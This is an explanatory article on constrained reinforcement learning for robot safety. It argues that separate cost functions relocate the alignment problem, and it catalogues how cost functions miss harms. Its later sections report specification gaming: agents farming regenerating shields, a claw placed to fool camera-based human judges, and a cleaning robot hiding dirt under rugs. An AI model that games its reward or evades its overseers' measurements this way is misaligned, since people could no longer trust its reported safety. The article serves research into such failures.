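# Errors in Safety Cost Functions for Robots, and Why Separate Constraints Do Not Solve Alignment

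## Rewards, costs and limits in robot learning

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to train robots and other machines by trial and error without letting them do harm. Many of its methods use a reward function to score progress on the task and a separate cost function to count unsafe events. The total cost must stay under a limit that the designer sets. This lets the designer state how much danger is acceptable without deciding how to weigh a collision against progress on the task. But people write the cost function too, and a mistake in it can produce a robot that passes its safety test and is still dangerous. Since at least 2019, researchers have disagreed about whether separating reward from cost helps make robots do what people intend or only moves that problem from the reward function to the cost function.

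### States, actions and reward

The usual model of a learning robot is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state s, which includes the robot's position, speed and relevant surroundings. The robot takes an action a, such as a motor command, and the world moves to a new state, partly by chance. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. In current systems, the policy is nearly always a neural network, and it often works from observations such as camera images because the robot cannot observe the full state.

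Training proceeds in episodes, runs of a set number of steps after which the world resets. At every step t the robot receives a reward r_t, and the sum over an episode is the return. Chance enters through the starting layout, the movement of other objects and the policy's own random choices, so one policy earns different returns in different episodes. What training tries to maximise is the average, or expected return:

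J_r(π) = E[ r_0 + r_1 + … + r_T ]

Many textbooks include a discount factor slightly below 1 that shrinks later rewards, but this changes little in what follows. A training algorithm runs the policy for a batch of episodes, estimates which actions led to more reward than usual, and adjusts the network to make those actions more likely. It repeats this for millions of steps. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm of this kind, keeps each adjustment small.

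### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number at each step, the cost c_t. Its expected total over an episode is J_c(π), which has the same form as the expected return with costs in place of rewards. The designer also picks a limit d. The problem is then to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

The policies that satisfy the condition form the feasible set, and the best policy is the one in that set with the highest expected return. A designer may use several cost functions, each with its own limit. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) list a limit on total cost among the most popular ways to state a safety requirement. An alternative is to limit the cost at every step. Limiting total cost is appealing partly because total cost has the same mathematical form as total reward, so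 the methods that estimate one can also estimate the other.

In control engineering, "cost" usually means the whole objective with its sign reversed, so a controller minimises cost where a learning robot maximises reward. The glossary in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) equates the reward of a stage with the opposite of its cost. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) use the same convention. A control engineer might define a robot arm's cost as its distance from a target, without considering safety. From here on, "cost" means only the separate count of unsafe events.

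### How training enforces the limit

The older alternative to a limit is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe event and train as usual. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable policy. With a constraint, the designer instead fixes the acceptable collision rate, and the training process raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

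Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the technical paper behind that announcement, argue that a designer using a fixed penalty cannot calculate before training which value will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too low, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too high, the robot may learn nothing.

Lagrangian methods automate the search for the fine. They train the policy on a combined score: the expected return, minus a multiplier λ times the amount by which expected cost exceeds the limit. Between updates to the policy, the algorithm compares the latest average cost with d and changes λ accordingly:

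λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_c(π) − d))

Here η is a small step size. When the robot exceeds its limit, the bracket is positive and λ rises. When the robot stays below the limit, λ falls, though never below zero. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, started λ at 1.0 and set η to 0.035. With a limit of 25, a first batch that averages 60 unsafe steps per episode raises λ to 2.225, and a later batch that averages 15 lowers it by 0.35.

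A worked example from Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, shows how changing λ affects behaviour. A drone that provides network coverage can either fly to a crowded spot and transmit at high power, or hover. Compared with the drone's average choice, the crowded spot is expected to bring 5.2 units more reward and 1.4 more cost, while hovering is expected to bring 2.8 more reward and 0.2 more cost. With λ at zero, only reward counts, so the crowded spot scores higher. With λ at 4, it scores 5.2 − 4 × 1.4 = −0.4, against 2.0 for hovering. Bista describes λ as a learned price on violating the constraint.

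If someone knew the right λ in advance, they could hold it fixed and solve an ordinary problem with no constraint, but Spoor and colleagues note that finding it can be as hard as the learning problem itself. When λ is instead adjusted during training, the update responds to accumulated past excess, so λ keeps rising while the robot is over the limit and can end up higher than necessary. The policy then becomes overly cautious, λ falls, and the violations return. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, described these swings and damped them with a PID controller, a standard device from control engineering that also reacts to the present size of the excess and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports smaller swings with a more elaborate controller, so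 far only in simulation. Bista's warning that a policy can break its limit while λ is still adapting applies to all these methods, so a physical robot may need other safeguards during training.

### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym because researchers were testing their methods in different environments and with different procedures, which made results hard to compare. It runs in a physics simulator and offers three robots. Point slides on a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for moving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and a third that rolls freely. Doggo walks on four legs, each with two controls at the hip and one at the knee, and is by far the hardest to train.

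Each robot's task can be to reach a series of goal positions, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of places. Five kinds of danger stand in the way.

- Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot should not enter.
- Vases are small blocks that stand for fragile objects.
- Pillars are fixed obstacles.
- Buttons are a danger when the robot presses the wrong one.
- Gremlins are objects that move around and that the robot must not touch.

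Combining three robots, three tasks and two densities of dangers gives 18 environments. Nine more have no dangers, so researchers can check whether a robot can learn the task at all. The layout changes at random at the start of every episode, so a policy cannot succeed by memorising a route.

By default, a step costs 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. In the benchmark experiments, all dangers counted the same, so the total cost of an episode was its number of unsafe steps. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the cost limit d to 25, which allows an average of one unsafe step in forty. Safety Gym supplies only the cost at each step, and the user chooses the limit.

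### Specification errors and optimisation errors

Ray and colleagues define alignment as the problem of ensuring that an agent behaves in accordance with the user's intentions, a phrasing they take from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). A training run contains a reward function, a cost function, a cost limit d and a procedure that searches for a policy, but not the intentions themselves. Unsafe behaviour can come from any of these four parts.

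The reward may be wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imagined robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward gives the vase no value.

The cost or the limit may be wrong. Suppose the designer of the box-moving robot adds a cost for broken vases, and the robot then finds a quick route that shorts out an electrical socket. The intended cost, which would capture every harm people want to avoid, includes this damage, but the written cost in the code leaves it out. Even if the code counts the right events, the limit d may allow 25 of them when the owner would accept none.

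Training may also fail by returning a policy whose expected cost is above d, even when the reward, the cost and the limit are all correct.

A wrong reward, cost or limit is a specification error. A failure of training to satisfy what the designer specified is an optimisation error. Amodei and colleagues drew much the same line when they sorted accidents by where in the process things went wrong, and their wording suggests a test: a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". So imagine flawless training. If the harm is still there, the specification is at fault. (They also had an intermediate case, in which the designer can recognise the right behaviour but cannot afford to check it often enough.)

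Optimisation errors are also easier for a developer to notice than specification errors. An optimisation error appears in the training record as an average cost above the limit. A specification error may not appear there, because the record measures the written cost, and an event that the written cost ignores adds nothing to the total.

The 2019 benchmark isolates optimisation error because it defines safety entirely by the written cost. Any excess over the limit of 25 therefore comes from training. Ray and colleagues compared plain PPO, which received no information about cost, with a Lagrangian version of PPO and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to calculate a policy change that respects the limit at each update. They scaled every result so that plain PPO scored 1.0. "Violation" measures how far the final average cost exceeded the limit, so 0 would mean that the average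 cost stayed within it.

| Method | Violation | Return | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.24 | 0.245 |
| CPO | 0.593 | 0.784 | 0.646 |
| Plain PPO, for comparison | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

These are averages over the 18 environments, with three training runs in each. CPO had the same cost function and limit as PPO-Lagrangian, yet on average it finished with more than half of the unconstrained robot's excess. Ray and colleagues attributed this to errors in the approximations that CPO relies on. Their finding contradicted a 2017 study in which CPO had done better. They warned that they had tuned all the methods by hand and that the scores were not the best each method could reach.

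PPO-Lagrangian came close to the limit but lost about three quarters of the return. With the Doggo robot, it met the limit almost exactly and its return was 0.0, so the robot was safe by the benchmark's measure but useless for the task.

Those figures are seven years old, but training still misses limits even when the limits are correct. Spoor and colleagues ran newer versions of such tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with ten training runs per setting. On the task in which Point must reach goals, none of their three ways of setting λ met a limit of 25 on average. A well-chosen fixed value ended at 25.48, the standard update at 25.52 and a PID-style update at 30.84. When they tightened the limit to 10, the fixed value and the standard update met it, at 8.49 and 9.06, but the PID-style update ended at 27.47. It also earned more than three times the return of either, which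 suggests how much more reward was available by exceeding the limit. They tried only one setting of the PID-style controller, and it did well on other tasks, so the result is weak evidence against that controller in particular.

Results also varied considerably between runs, so a method that complies on average can still produce individual robots that do not. Spoor and colleagues stress that Lagrangian methods do not strictly enforce a constraint, and they ask whether practitioners should train against a tighter limit than the one they need. A tighter limit would leave some margin for imperfect training, but it would not help with a danger that the cost function leaves out.

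## Why a separate cost moves the alignment problem

A robot can stay under its limit and still cause a harm that its cost function doesn't count. People who favour a separate cost function mostly argue that it is very hard to choose how large a penalty should be. Their critics reply that the hardest part is knowing what to penalise, and that a limit doesn't help with that. Both sides have a good case because they are worried about different mistakes.

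### The case for separation

Ray and colleagues start from the practice of other engineers, who make a system safe by setting requirements that keep it away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. A single reward function has no such requirements. It only assigns each hazard a penalty, like the self-driving car's penalty for a collision, and the robot will accept the hazard if the task reward is larger. Bista adds that a penalty may also fail because the network misjudges the value of unfamiliar situations.

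The designer also cannot work out the right penalty in advance. Ray and colleagues describe this as the lack of an invertible map between the desired safety level and the correct penalty. Training with a given penalty produces a policy with some level of safety. To choose the penalty that produces a desired level, the designer would have to know which shortcuts the robot can find and how much reward each one brings, which is what training is used to discover. With a limit instead of a penalty, the designer specifies the safety level directly.

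Safety requirements also usually have a point beyond which reducing the hazard further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A limit marks that point, whereas a penalty keeps rewarding extra caution until the hazard reaches zero. Finally, a fixed penalty may produce a safe policy by the end of training without preventing accidents during training. Ray and colleagues wrote that constraints solve this problem too, but that was too optimistic for Lagrangian methods, because a policy can break its limit while λ is still adapting.

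Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), who were interested in computer-controlled video game characters, tested how hard it is to find good penalties by trial and error in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent had to cross an arena to a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They gave each requirement its own penalty and tried seven sizes for each, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward.

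When Roy and colleagues imposed only the marker requirement, all seven penalty sizes produced policies that met it, and many of those policies also did well at reaching the goal. Adding the lava requirement meant 49 training runs to cover the combinations, and only two produced a policy that met both requirements and performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs did. Seven sizes per penalty is a coarse grid, and they accept that expert knowledge or a better search method would reduce the work. But each new requirement multiplies the grid by seven, so the method scales badly however skilled the designer is.

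Limits are easier to choose only if the cost has meaningful units. Roy and colleagues mention an earlier project whose researchers had to train a robot without constraints to see what range of costs was normal before they could pick limits. They instead use only costs of 1 or 0, as Safety Gym does by default, with a separate cost for each behaviour. The average cost per step is then the share of time that the agent spends on that behaviour, so a designer can choose a limit of 0.01, meaning "in the lava at most 1% of the time", without running anything first.

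This is good evidence that penalties are hard to set, but it doesn't show whether a designer will think of the right behaviours to count, because the experiment started from a complete list of those behaviours. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the constrained framework allows cost functions of any form, which may again lead to unforeseen behaviour.

### The critique, and two feasible sets

Ray and colleagues reported the main objection to their own proposal. Reward functions that look correct have produced unsafe behaviour. A constrained problem still needs a reward function, and usually cost functions as well, and errors in either could also make the robot unsafe. On this view, constrained learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". Ray and colleagues did not name anyone who held this view, but they connected it with a large body of safety research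 that tried to replace handwritten safety specifications with objectives derived from human data. Researchers in that tradition expected a handwritten specification to leave out some unsafe behaviours and accidentally encourage others.

One argument for constraints also supports the critics' case. Ray and colleagues point out that cost functions can express a vast range of constraints. They base this on the reward hypothesis, which holds that a reward function can describe any goal. If cost functions are as flexible as reward functions, there are just as many ways to write the wrong one.

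The objection becomes more exact with two feasible sets in place of one. Let c be the intended cost and d the limit that people would choose if they understood the situation fully. Let ĉ and d̂ be the written versions. Then

F = all policies with J_c(π) ≤ d

F̂ = all policies with J_ĉ(π) ≤ d̂

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return in F̂. Nobody computes F, because nobody has c. The written cost may forbid some safe policies, which are in F but not in F̂, and losing them can make the robot slower or less useful. It may also allow unsafe policies, called false acceptances, which are in F̂ but not in F. The robot becomes unsafe if the policy with the highest expected return in F̂ is a false acceptance. Because unsafe shortcuts often have high returns, a search for reward is more likely to select a false acceptance than a random draw from F̂ would be.

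So the written cost does not have to equal the intended cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), which learns both the cost function and the limit, requires only that the learned constraint be functionally equivalent to the true one. For example, doubling every cost and the limit leaves the feasible set unchanged. Safety does not even require equivalence. If ĉ is at least as large as c in every situation and d̂ is no higher than d, every policy in F̂ is also in F, so the error can reduce performance but not safety. But a designer can overcount only the hazards that someone has thought of, and ĉ is zero for the rest.

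*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of robots and other agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, distinguishes omitting a hazard entirely from cost underestimation. In cost underestimation, the designer has named the hazard, but the system predicts that it is smaller than it really is. The survey adds that simulating the constraint costs cannot reveal a real hazard that the specification omits. Simulation can help with an underestimate if the simulator is more accurate than the robot's own model.

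### A delivery robot with three routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take a detour around a warehouse, drive down an aisle, or cut through the loading bay. The bay is quickest, but people work there. The limit on average cost is 1 per trip. The table gives each route's reward, its intended cost, and its score if the designer uses a fixed λ of 1.5 instead of a limit. The last two columns give the written cost and the resulting score for a robot whose sensor misses some of the people in the bay, which lowers the cost there from 3 to 1.

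| Route | Reward | Intended cost | Score, correct cost | Written cost, faulty sensor | Score, faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 6 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Aisle | 8 | 1 | 6.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Loading bay | 10 | 3 | 5.5 | 1 | 8.5 |

With the correct cost, both methods choose the aisle. The limit rules out using the bay on every trip, and the aisle earns more reward than the detour. Because the limit applies to an average, the robot could also vary its route, but this would earn less reward than always using the aisle. Using the bay on one trip in three and the detour on the others also averages a cost of 1, but it earns an average reward of only 7.33.

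With the faulty sensor, both methods choose the bay. Its written cost is within the limit, its reward is the highest, and its score at λ = 1.5 beats the others easily. The training log shows an average cost of 1 against a limit of 1. The people in the bay face three times the danger that the designer meant to allow, and nothing in the log distinguishes this robot from one that is working properly. (*Towards Safe World Models* would probably class this as an underestimate, since the designer did think of people in the bay. In the log it makes no difference.)

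Adjusting the penalty does not repair the mistake. The aisle and the bay now have the same written cost, and the bay earns more reward, so the bay scores higher than the aisle at every value of λ. The robot takes the bay when λ is below 4 and the detour when λ is above 4. A somewhat tighter limit does not work either. If the designer cuts the limit to 0.5, the robot can alternate between the bay and the detour, which meets the limit but gives an average intended cost of 1.5, still too high. To bring the intended cost down to 1, the designer would have to cut the limit to a third, and would already have to know about the fault to choose that number.

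### Why the limit and the penalty fail together

The agreement between the two methods in both halves of the table is expected. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the best return achievable within a limit equals the best score under a well-chosen penalty.

Call the best return within the limit P. For any λ of zero or more, let

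D(λ) = the highest value, over all policies, of J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d).

If a policy respects the limit, its bracket is zero or less, so its score is at least as high as its return. D(λ) is therefore never lower than P. The duality gap is the difference between P and the minimum of D(λ) over λ. With the correct costs in the warehouse, P is 8, the reward for the aisle. At λ = 1.5 the aisle has the highest score, 8 − 1.5 × (1 − 1) = 8, so D(1.5) equals P and the gap is zero.

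Paternain and colleagues show that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap, even though expected return is not a concave function of the policy and many non-concave problems do have a gap. They describe each policy by the share of its time it spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares, and for any two policies there is a third whose shares are an average of theirs. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, so a line whose slope is a suitable constant penalty per unit of cost can touch its graph at any point. The proof assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that at least one policy stays strictly below the limit. For neural network policies, the result holds approximately, and the error shrinks as the network gets better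 at approximating arbitrary policies.

The term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising the score is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. If the gap is zero, a single reward function made from the same r and c also attains the best value achievable under the constraint. A person who doubts that designers can write a reward function that covers every harm has no reason to be more confident about c. The constraint adds no information about harm that c lacks, and if c gives an event a cost of zero, its penalty λc stays zero however large λ becomes.

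The theorem fails in some settings. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers a designer who knows the world's transition probabilities only within some range and has to plan for the worst case. It constructs an example in which the duality gap is above zero, so no penalty gives quite the same value as the limit. The gap closes when the range shrinks to a single value. The critics' argument still holds when there is a gap, because the limit still applies only to the written cost.

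The theorem also helps defenders of constraints. Paternain and colleagues note that penalties and limits give the same set of best trade-offs between reward and cost, but that the relation between a given limit and its penalty is not simple, and that stating the limit is often considerably easier. Ray and colleagues made the same argument about the missing map. The designer can reach the same outcomes either way, but is more likely to pick the right one with a limit.

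### Equal values, different policies

The equality concerns values, so maximising r − λc with the right λ does not guarantee a policy that respects the limit. In the warehouse with correct costs, if the limit is raised to 2, the best policy uses the aisle on half the trips and the bay on the other half, for a reward of 9 and a cost of exactly 2. The matching λ is 1. The aisle then scores 8 − 1 = 7 and the bay scores 10 − 3 = 7, so they tie, as does every mixture of them. An algorithm that maximises r − c may return the even mixture, but it may also return the policy that always uses the bay, whose cost of 3 exceeds the limit. With a slightly lower λ it always returns the bay policy, and with a slightly higher λ it always returns the policy that only uses the aisle.

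*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a case where the penalty helps even less. A robot has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a place between them. Each region has its own λ, which acts as a bonus for being there. If both are below 1, the robot spends half its time in the middle, which leaves too little for the two regions. If either rises above 1, the robot settles permanently in the region with the larger bonus. If both equal 1, every policy gets the same score, so the score gives no guidance. Yet the solution is simply to choose between the two available moves with equal probability at every step.

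*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the mathematics, traces the difficulty to the need for randomness. An ordinary learning problem always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness, but a constrained problem may not, so an algorithm that solves ordinary problems can return a wrong answer to a constrained one. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time at random, every strategy wins equally often on average, but if the opponent can adapt, the only safe strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability.

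Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose continuing to update λ after training, while the robot works. The multiplier then records how far the robot has fallen behind on each requirement, and the robot switches policy whenever one shortfall grows too large. They prove that the long-run averages meet the requirements, even if no single policy does. People may find this hard to accept in a machine that can hurt someone. The blog post makes a similar point about autonomous driving, predicting that randomised policies will cause problems with accountability and explanation.

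So a designer can use limits to specify some behaviours that no fixed weighting of the same quantities can specify, which makes a constraint more than a penalty in different notation. This does not answer the critics of 2019, because limits only add ways to balance the quantities that the designer has already listed.

### A correct cost with a wrong reward

The error can also be in the reward. Suppose the warehouse robot has a perfect cost function, but a scanner on the detour registers each parcel as delivered while it is still on board. The written reward for the detour rises from 6 to 11, while its real value falls to zero. The detour now has the highest reward and no cost, so the robot chooses it under any limit and any λ. It drives around the warehouse all day without hurting anyone or delivering anything. This is not what its owner intended, so the robot is misaligned even though its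 constraint is correct.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint while exploiting a reward that fails to capture the true objective. The paper includes a test on a ten-by-ten grid with three trap squares, which pay a reward although the designer does not want the agent to visit them. In the last 100 episodes of training, an agent trained with constrained policy optimization visited the traps about 4,301 times, against 4,290 for one trained with a standard unconstrained algorithm. The world is very simple, and a working constraint on the traps would have reduced the visits, so the result mainly illustrates that a constrained algorithm gives no protection from a bad reward unless the cost function covers the same behaviour.

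The two mistakes have different consequences, which is a real advantage of the split. If the written feasible set is correct and training succeeds, the robot's policy lies within it whatever the reward function is. Suppose the cost is correct, but the designer overestimated the reward for the loading bay and wrote 14 instead of 10. Under a fixed λ of 1.5, the bay would score 14 − 4.5 = 9.5, and the robot would use it on every trip, at an average cost of 3. Under a limit of 1, the robot could use the bay on at most one trip in three, and λ would rise to about 2.7 to enforce this. A mistake in the reward therefore makes the robot less useful under a limit, but under a fixed penalty it can also make the robot dangerous.

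### How much the replies answer

Ray and colleagues gave two replies to the critique. The first was that constraints are compatible with learning from people, since any technique that learns a reward function from human data can also learn a cost function. OpenAI listed combining constraints with human preferences among the three open problems that interested it most. Learning the cost function answers the complaint that people cannot write down everything that matters, because they no longer have to. But the feasible set of a learned cost function may also be wrong.

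When a cost is learned from demonstrations, an error in the reward can cause an error in the cost. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that many combinations of reward and constraint can account for the same demonstrations, and that methods for inferring constraints usually avoid this problem by assuming that the reward is known. For example, if human couriers always take the aisle, which has a reward of 8, a program that assigns the bay a reward of 10 will infer that something forbids the bay. A program that assigns the bay a reward of 7 may learn no constraint at all, because the higher reward for the aisle already explains the couriers' choice.

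The second reply was that separating instructions into "do"s and "don't"s may make safety easier to learn and to transfer between tasks. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, but a cost for striking a human is relevant whatever the robot is building. This is plausible, but Ray and colleagues called it a conjecture and did not test it. Reuse would also spread mistakes. If the cost for striking a human depends on a sensor that fails to detect people who are crouching, every robot that reuses the cost will have the same flaw, although a single repair would benefit all of them.

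Neither reply addresses the critique's central claim, that a wrong cost function can produce an unsafe robot whose records look perfect. That claim is correct, and the duality result suggests that a better way of enforcing the limit won't change it. The critique is a much weaker argument for going back to a single reward function. A separate cost does move the alignment problem around, but it also makes the problem smaller. A designer who uses a single reward must still decide which harms to count, has to guess the weights as well, and loses the protection that a correct cost gives against a faulty reward.

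A separate cost may also move the alignment problem to a place where it is easier to review. Joshua Achiam, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, returned to the subject in his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers have procedures for listing hazards early in a project, turning them into requirements and reviewing those requirements at key decisions. They also expect risks to come from interactions between parts as well as from individual parts. Achiam thought that most AI safety researchers did not know these methods, and that some had gone too far in concluding that the old methods of specification were useless because behaviour is hard to specify. Such a review can examine an explicit list of costs line by line, which is difficult to do with a single reward that mixes safety and task.

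That benefit depends on somebody carrying out the review, which research on constrained learning had not done. Achiam conceded that Safety Gym's hazards are crude and that the benchmark can test whether a learning procedure is well designed but not whether a robot is safe to deploy. In an example from the thesis, even the best constrained learning algorithm will not make a question-answering system give reliable medical advice unless somebody has first assembled correct medical data and a way to measure the answers against it.

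## What the cost function fails to count or counts wrongly

The robot's total cost counts a harm correctly only if four conditions hold at the step where the harm happens. The cost function needs a term for that harm. The term has to measure the harm itself, or something that stays closely tied to it. A sensor has to detect the event, and the resulting number has to reflect how bad it was. A line-by-line review of the kind Achiam had in mind can catch mistakes in all four, but some are hard to see on paper.

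### Harms with no term

Safety Gym deliberately assigns no cost to two dangers. In Goal1, the easier constrained version of the goal task, the robot has to avoid hazards, and the scene also contains one vase. Ray and colleagues state that the robot is not penalized for hitting the vase. The same is true of the pillar in Push1. The harder versions, Goal2 and Push2, do assign costs for vases and pillars. The software produces a separate cost signal only for the kinds of object that have a constraint, so Goal1 has no signal for the vase, and a robot that hits it in every episode can have the same cost record as one that never touches it.

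This omission does no damage in a benchmark, and Ray and colleagues tell users about it, but the pillar and the vase still show how an omission can affect training. Hitting an uncounted object changes the reward or the cost only indirectly, so the robot's behaviour towards it depends on whether contact helps with the task. A robot that drives into the pillar stops and loses reward, so the reward partly discourages collisions that the cost function doesn't count. The vase moves when pushed, so driving through it may delay the robot very little.

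A correct cost for one danger can also make an uncounted danger worse. Suppose the direct route to the goal crosses a hazard for five steps, and the quickest way round the hazard runs through the vase. A robot trained on reward alone takes the direct route and misses the vase. If each step in the hazard adds 1 to the cost, then once λ is high enough, the robot goes round the hazard and hits the vase on every trip. Its recorded cost per trip falls from 5 to 0. A designer who watched only that number would conclude that the constraint had worked, though it had only kept the robot out of the hazard.

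People can find some omissions by comparing two outcomes that the cost function scores equally and noticing that they strongly prefer one. But someone has to think of the comparison, and the box-moving robot's designer had no reason to ask about electrical sockets.

### Stand-ins for harm

Designers often cannot count the harm they care about, so they count something easier to measure. In Safety Gym, for example, hazards are circles that add to the cost when the robot enters them but have no physical effect. On a real factory floor, such a circle might mark the area around a workbench where people usually stand. The cost function would then penalize the robot for entering the circle when nobody is there, but not for hitting a person who has stepped outside it.

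*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems, gives two reasons why stand-ins for the true objective are often unavoidable. The true objective may be too rare an event to learn from, or too hard to specify. Both reasons apply to safety. Nobody wants a robot to learn from a large sample of injuries, and very sparse costs also cause other training problems. Nor can a programmer directly code "do not frighten the residents".

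A stand-in may track the harm well in ordinary behaviour but badly in the behaviour that training finds. Dharna and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, usually summarised as the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In one of their cases, researchers rewarded a team of agents in the game StarCraft II for damaging enemy units, including their shields. One type of enemy can regenerate its shields, so the agents learned to let the shields recover and damage them again instead of killing the units.

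That stand-in was part of a reward, so the agents learned to increase it. When the stand-in is part of a cost, training reduces it, but the harm may stay the same. For example, a designer might penalize a mobile robot for moving fast near people, because speed is usually associated with injury. The robot then receives no penalty for moving slowly, even when it pins someone against a wall. If the task reward favours squeezing past people in corridors, the robot will learn to do so slowly.

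Reading the cost function may not be enough to spot this, because whether a stand-in works also depends on the surroundings. Dharna and colleagues recount how an agent in a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and outscored human players by 20% on average without finishing the race. They think the agent would probably not have learned to do this on a slightly different track, and they conclude that designers have to examine the whole environment, not just the reward function. The same applies to costs, since a penalty on speed might be adequate in an open warehouse but not in other surroundings.

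### Sensors that miss the event

Even a cost term for the right harm works only if the robot's sensors can detect that harm. The cost is computed from sensor readings, so two situations that produce the same readings get the same cost, even if the harm occurs in only one of them.

Some sensor errors are easy to correct. Suppose a contact sensor misses 40% of collisions at random. On average, every policy's recorded cost is then 60% of its true cost, so the misses do not change which of two policies looks safer. A designer who wants at most 25 collisions per episode and knows the miss rate can set the limit to 15 and get the same feasible set as with a perfect sensor.

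This correction stops working when the miss rate depends on what the robot does. If the sensor works at the front of the robot but fails at the back, a policy that reverses into things looks safer than one that drives into them forwards. No single adjustment to the limit is right for both policies. Training makes the problem worse, because a policy that spends more time in the sensor's blind spots can collect more reward before reaching the limit.

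A robot can itself create a blind spot. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which a person watched short clips of a robot claw, filmed from a single camera, and judged which came closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding something it had never touched. Relying on human judgment did not prevent the error, and the researchers fixed it by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth. The judges were scoring success at a task, but a person who flags unsafe moments from a single camera view would have the same weakness.

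### Unequal harms with equal costs

Safety Gym's default cost does not depend on severity. A robot that brushes a vase receives a cost of 1, the same as a robot that hits it at full speed. Because the benchmark experiments also combined all dangers into a single cost of 1 or 0, a robot that hit a vase while standing in a hazard received the same cost as a robot that did only one of these.

This can make the lesser of two harms count as the greater. A robot that leans gently against a vase for 20 steps incurs a cost of 20, while one that smashes into it and bounces off at once may incur a cost of 1. Under a limit of 25, the second robot could do this 25 times in an episode and still comply. Ray and colleagues defend their use of average cost as a safety measure partly by arguing that equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal risk. That is reasonable if the unsafe events are roughly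 alike, but it fails if training can replace many mild contacts with a few violent ones, which it will tend to do whenever the violent ones save time.

A graded cost would record severity, but it would lose some of the plain meaning that led Roy and colleagues to use only ones and zeros. If a brush costs 1 and a hard impact costs 50, the designer has decided that one hard impact is as bad as 50 brushes, which is the kind of exchange rate that separate constraints were supposed to make unnecessary. (Giving some events a negative cost creates another difficulty, since good behaviour could then pay for bad.)

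A designer can avoid setting an exchange rate between brushes and hard impacts by giving each its own cost and limit. Safety Gym would allow something close to this, because its users can configure the cost functions and read a separate signal for each kind of danger. But someone still has to choose the speed at which an impact counts as hard, and an impact just below that speed will count as a brush.

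### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) reports a small experiment that combines several of these errors in a simulation simple enough to account for every unit of harm. A robot moves around a five-by-five grid called CleaningGridWorld, where four squares contain dirt and one contains a bin. Each episode lasts 40 steps. At each step, the robot can move in one of four directions, vacuum, or put a rug over the dirt on its square. It can carry only one unit of dirt at a time, and it empties its load by vacuuming while on the bin's square.

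The reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the squares that do not look dirty. The owner wants dirt in the bin, and Osei calls the number of units of dirt delivered there the true reward, but the robot never receives this reward during training. It can therefore game the sensor by covering dirt with a rug or by picking dirt up and keeping it, since the square looks clean either way.

Osei first checked that the sensor gave similar readings for good and bad cleaning. On 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that covered dirt with rugs got a final reading of 24.0, the maximum, and delivered nothing. A hand-written honest policy averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units. A robot trained only on the sensor then learned a policy that used two rugs and delivered nothing.

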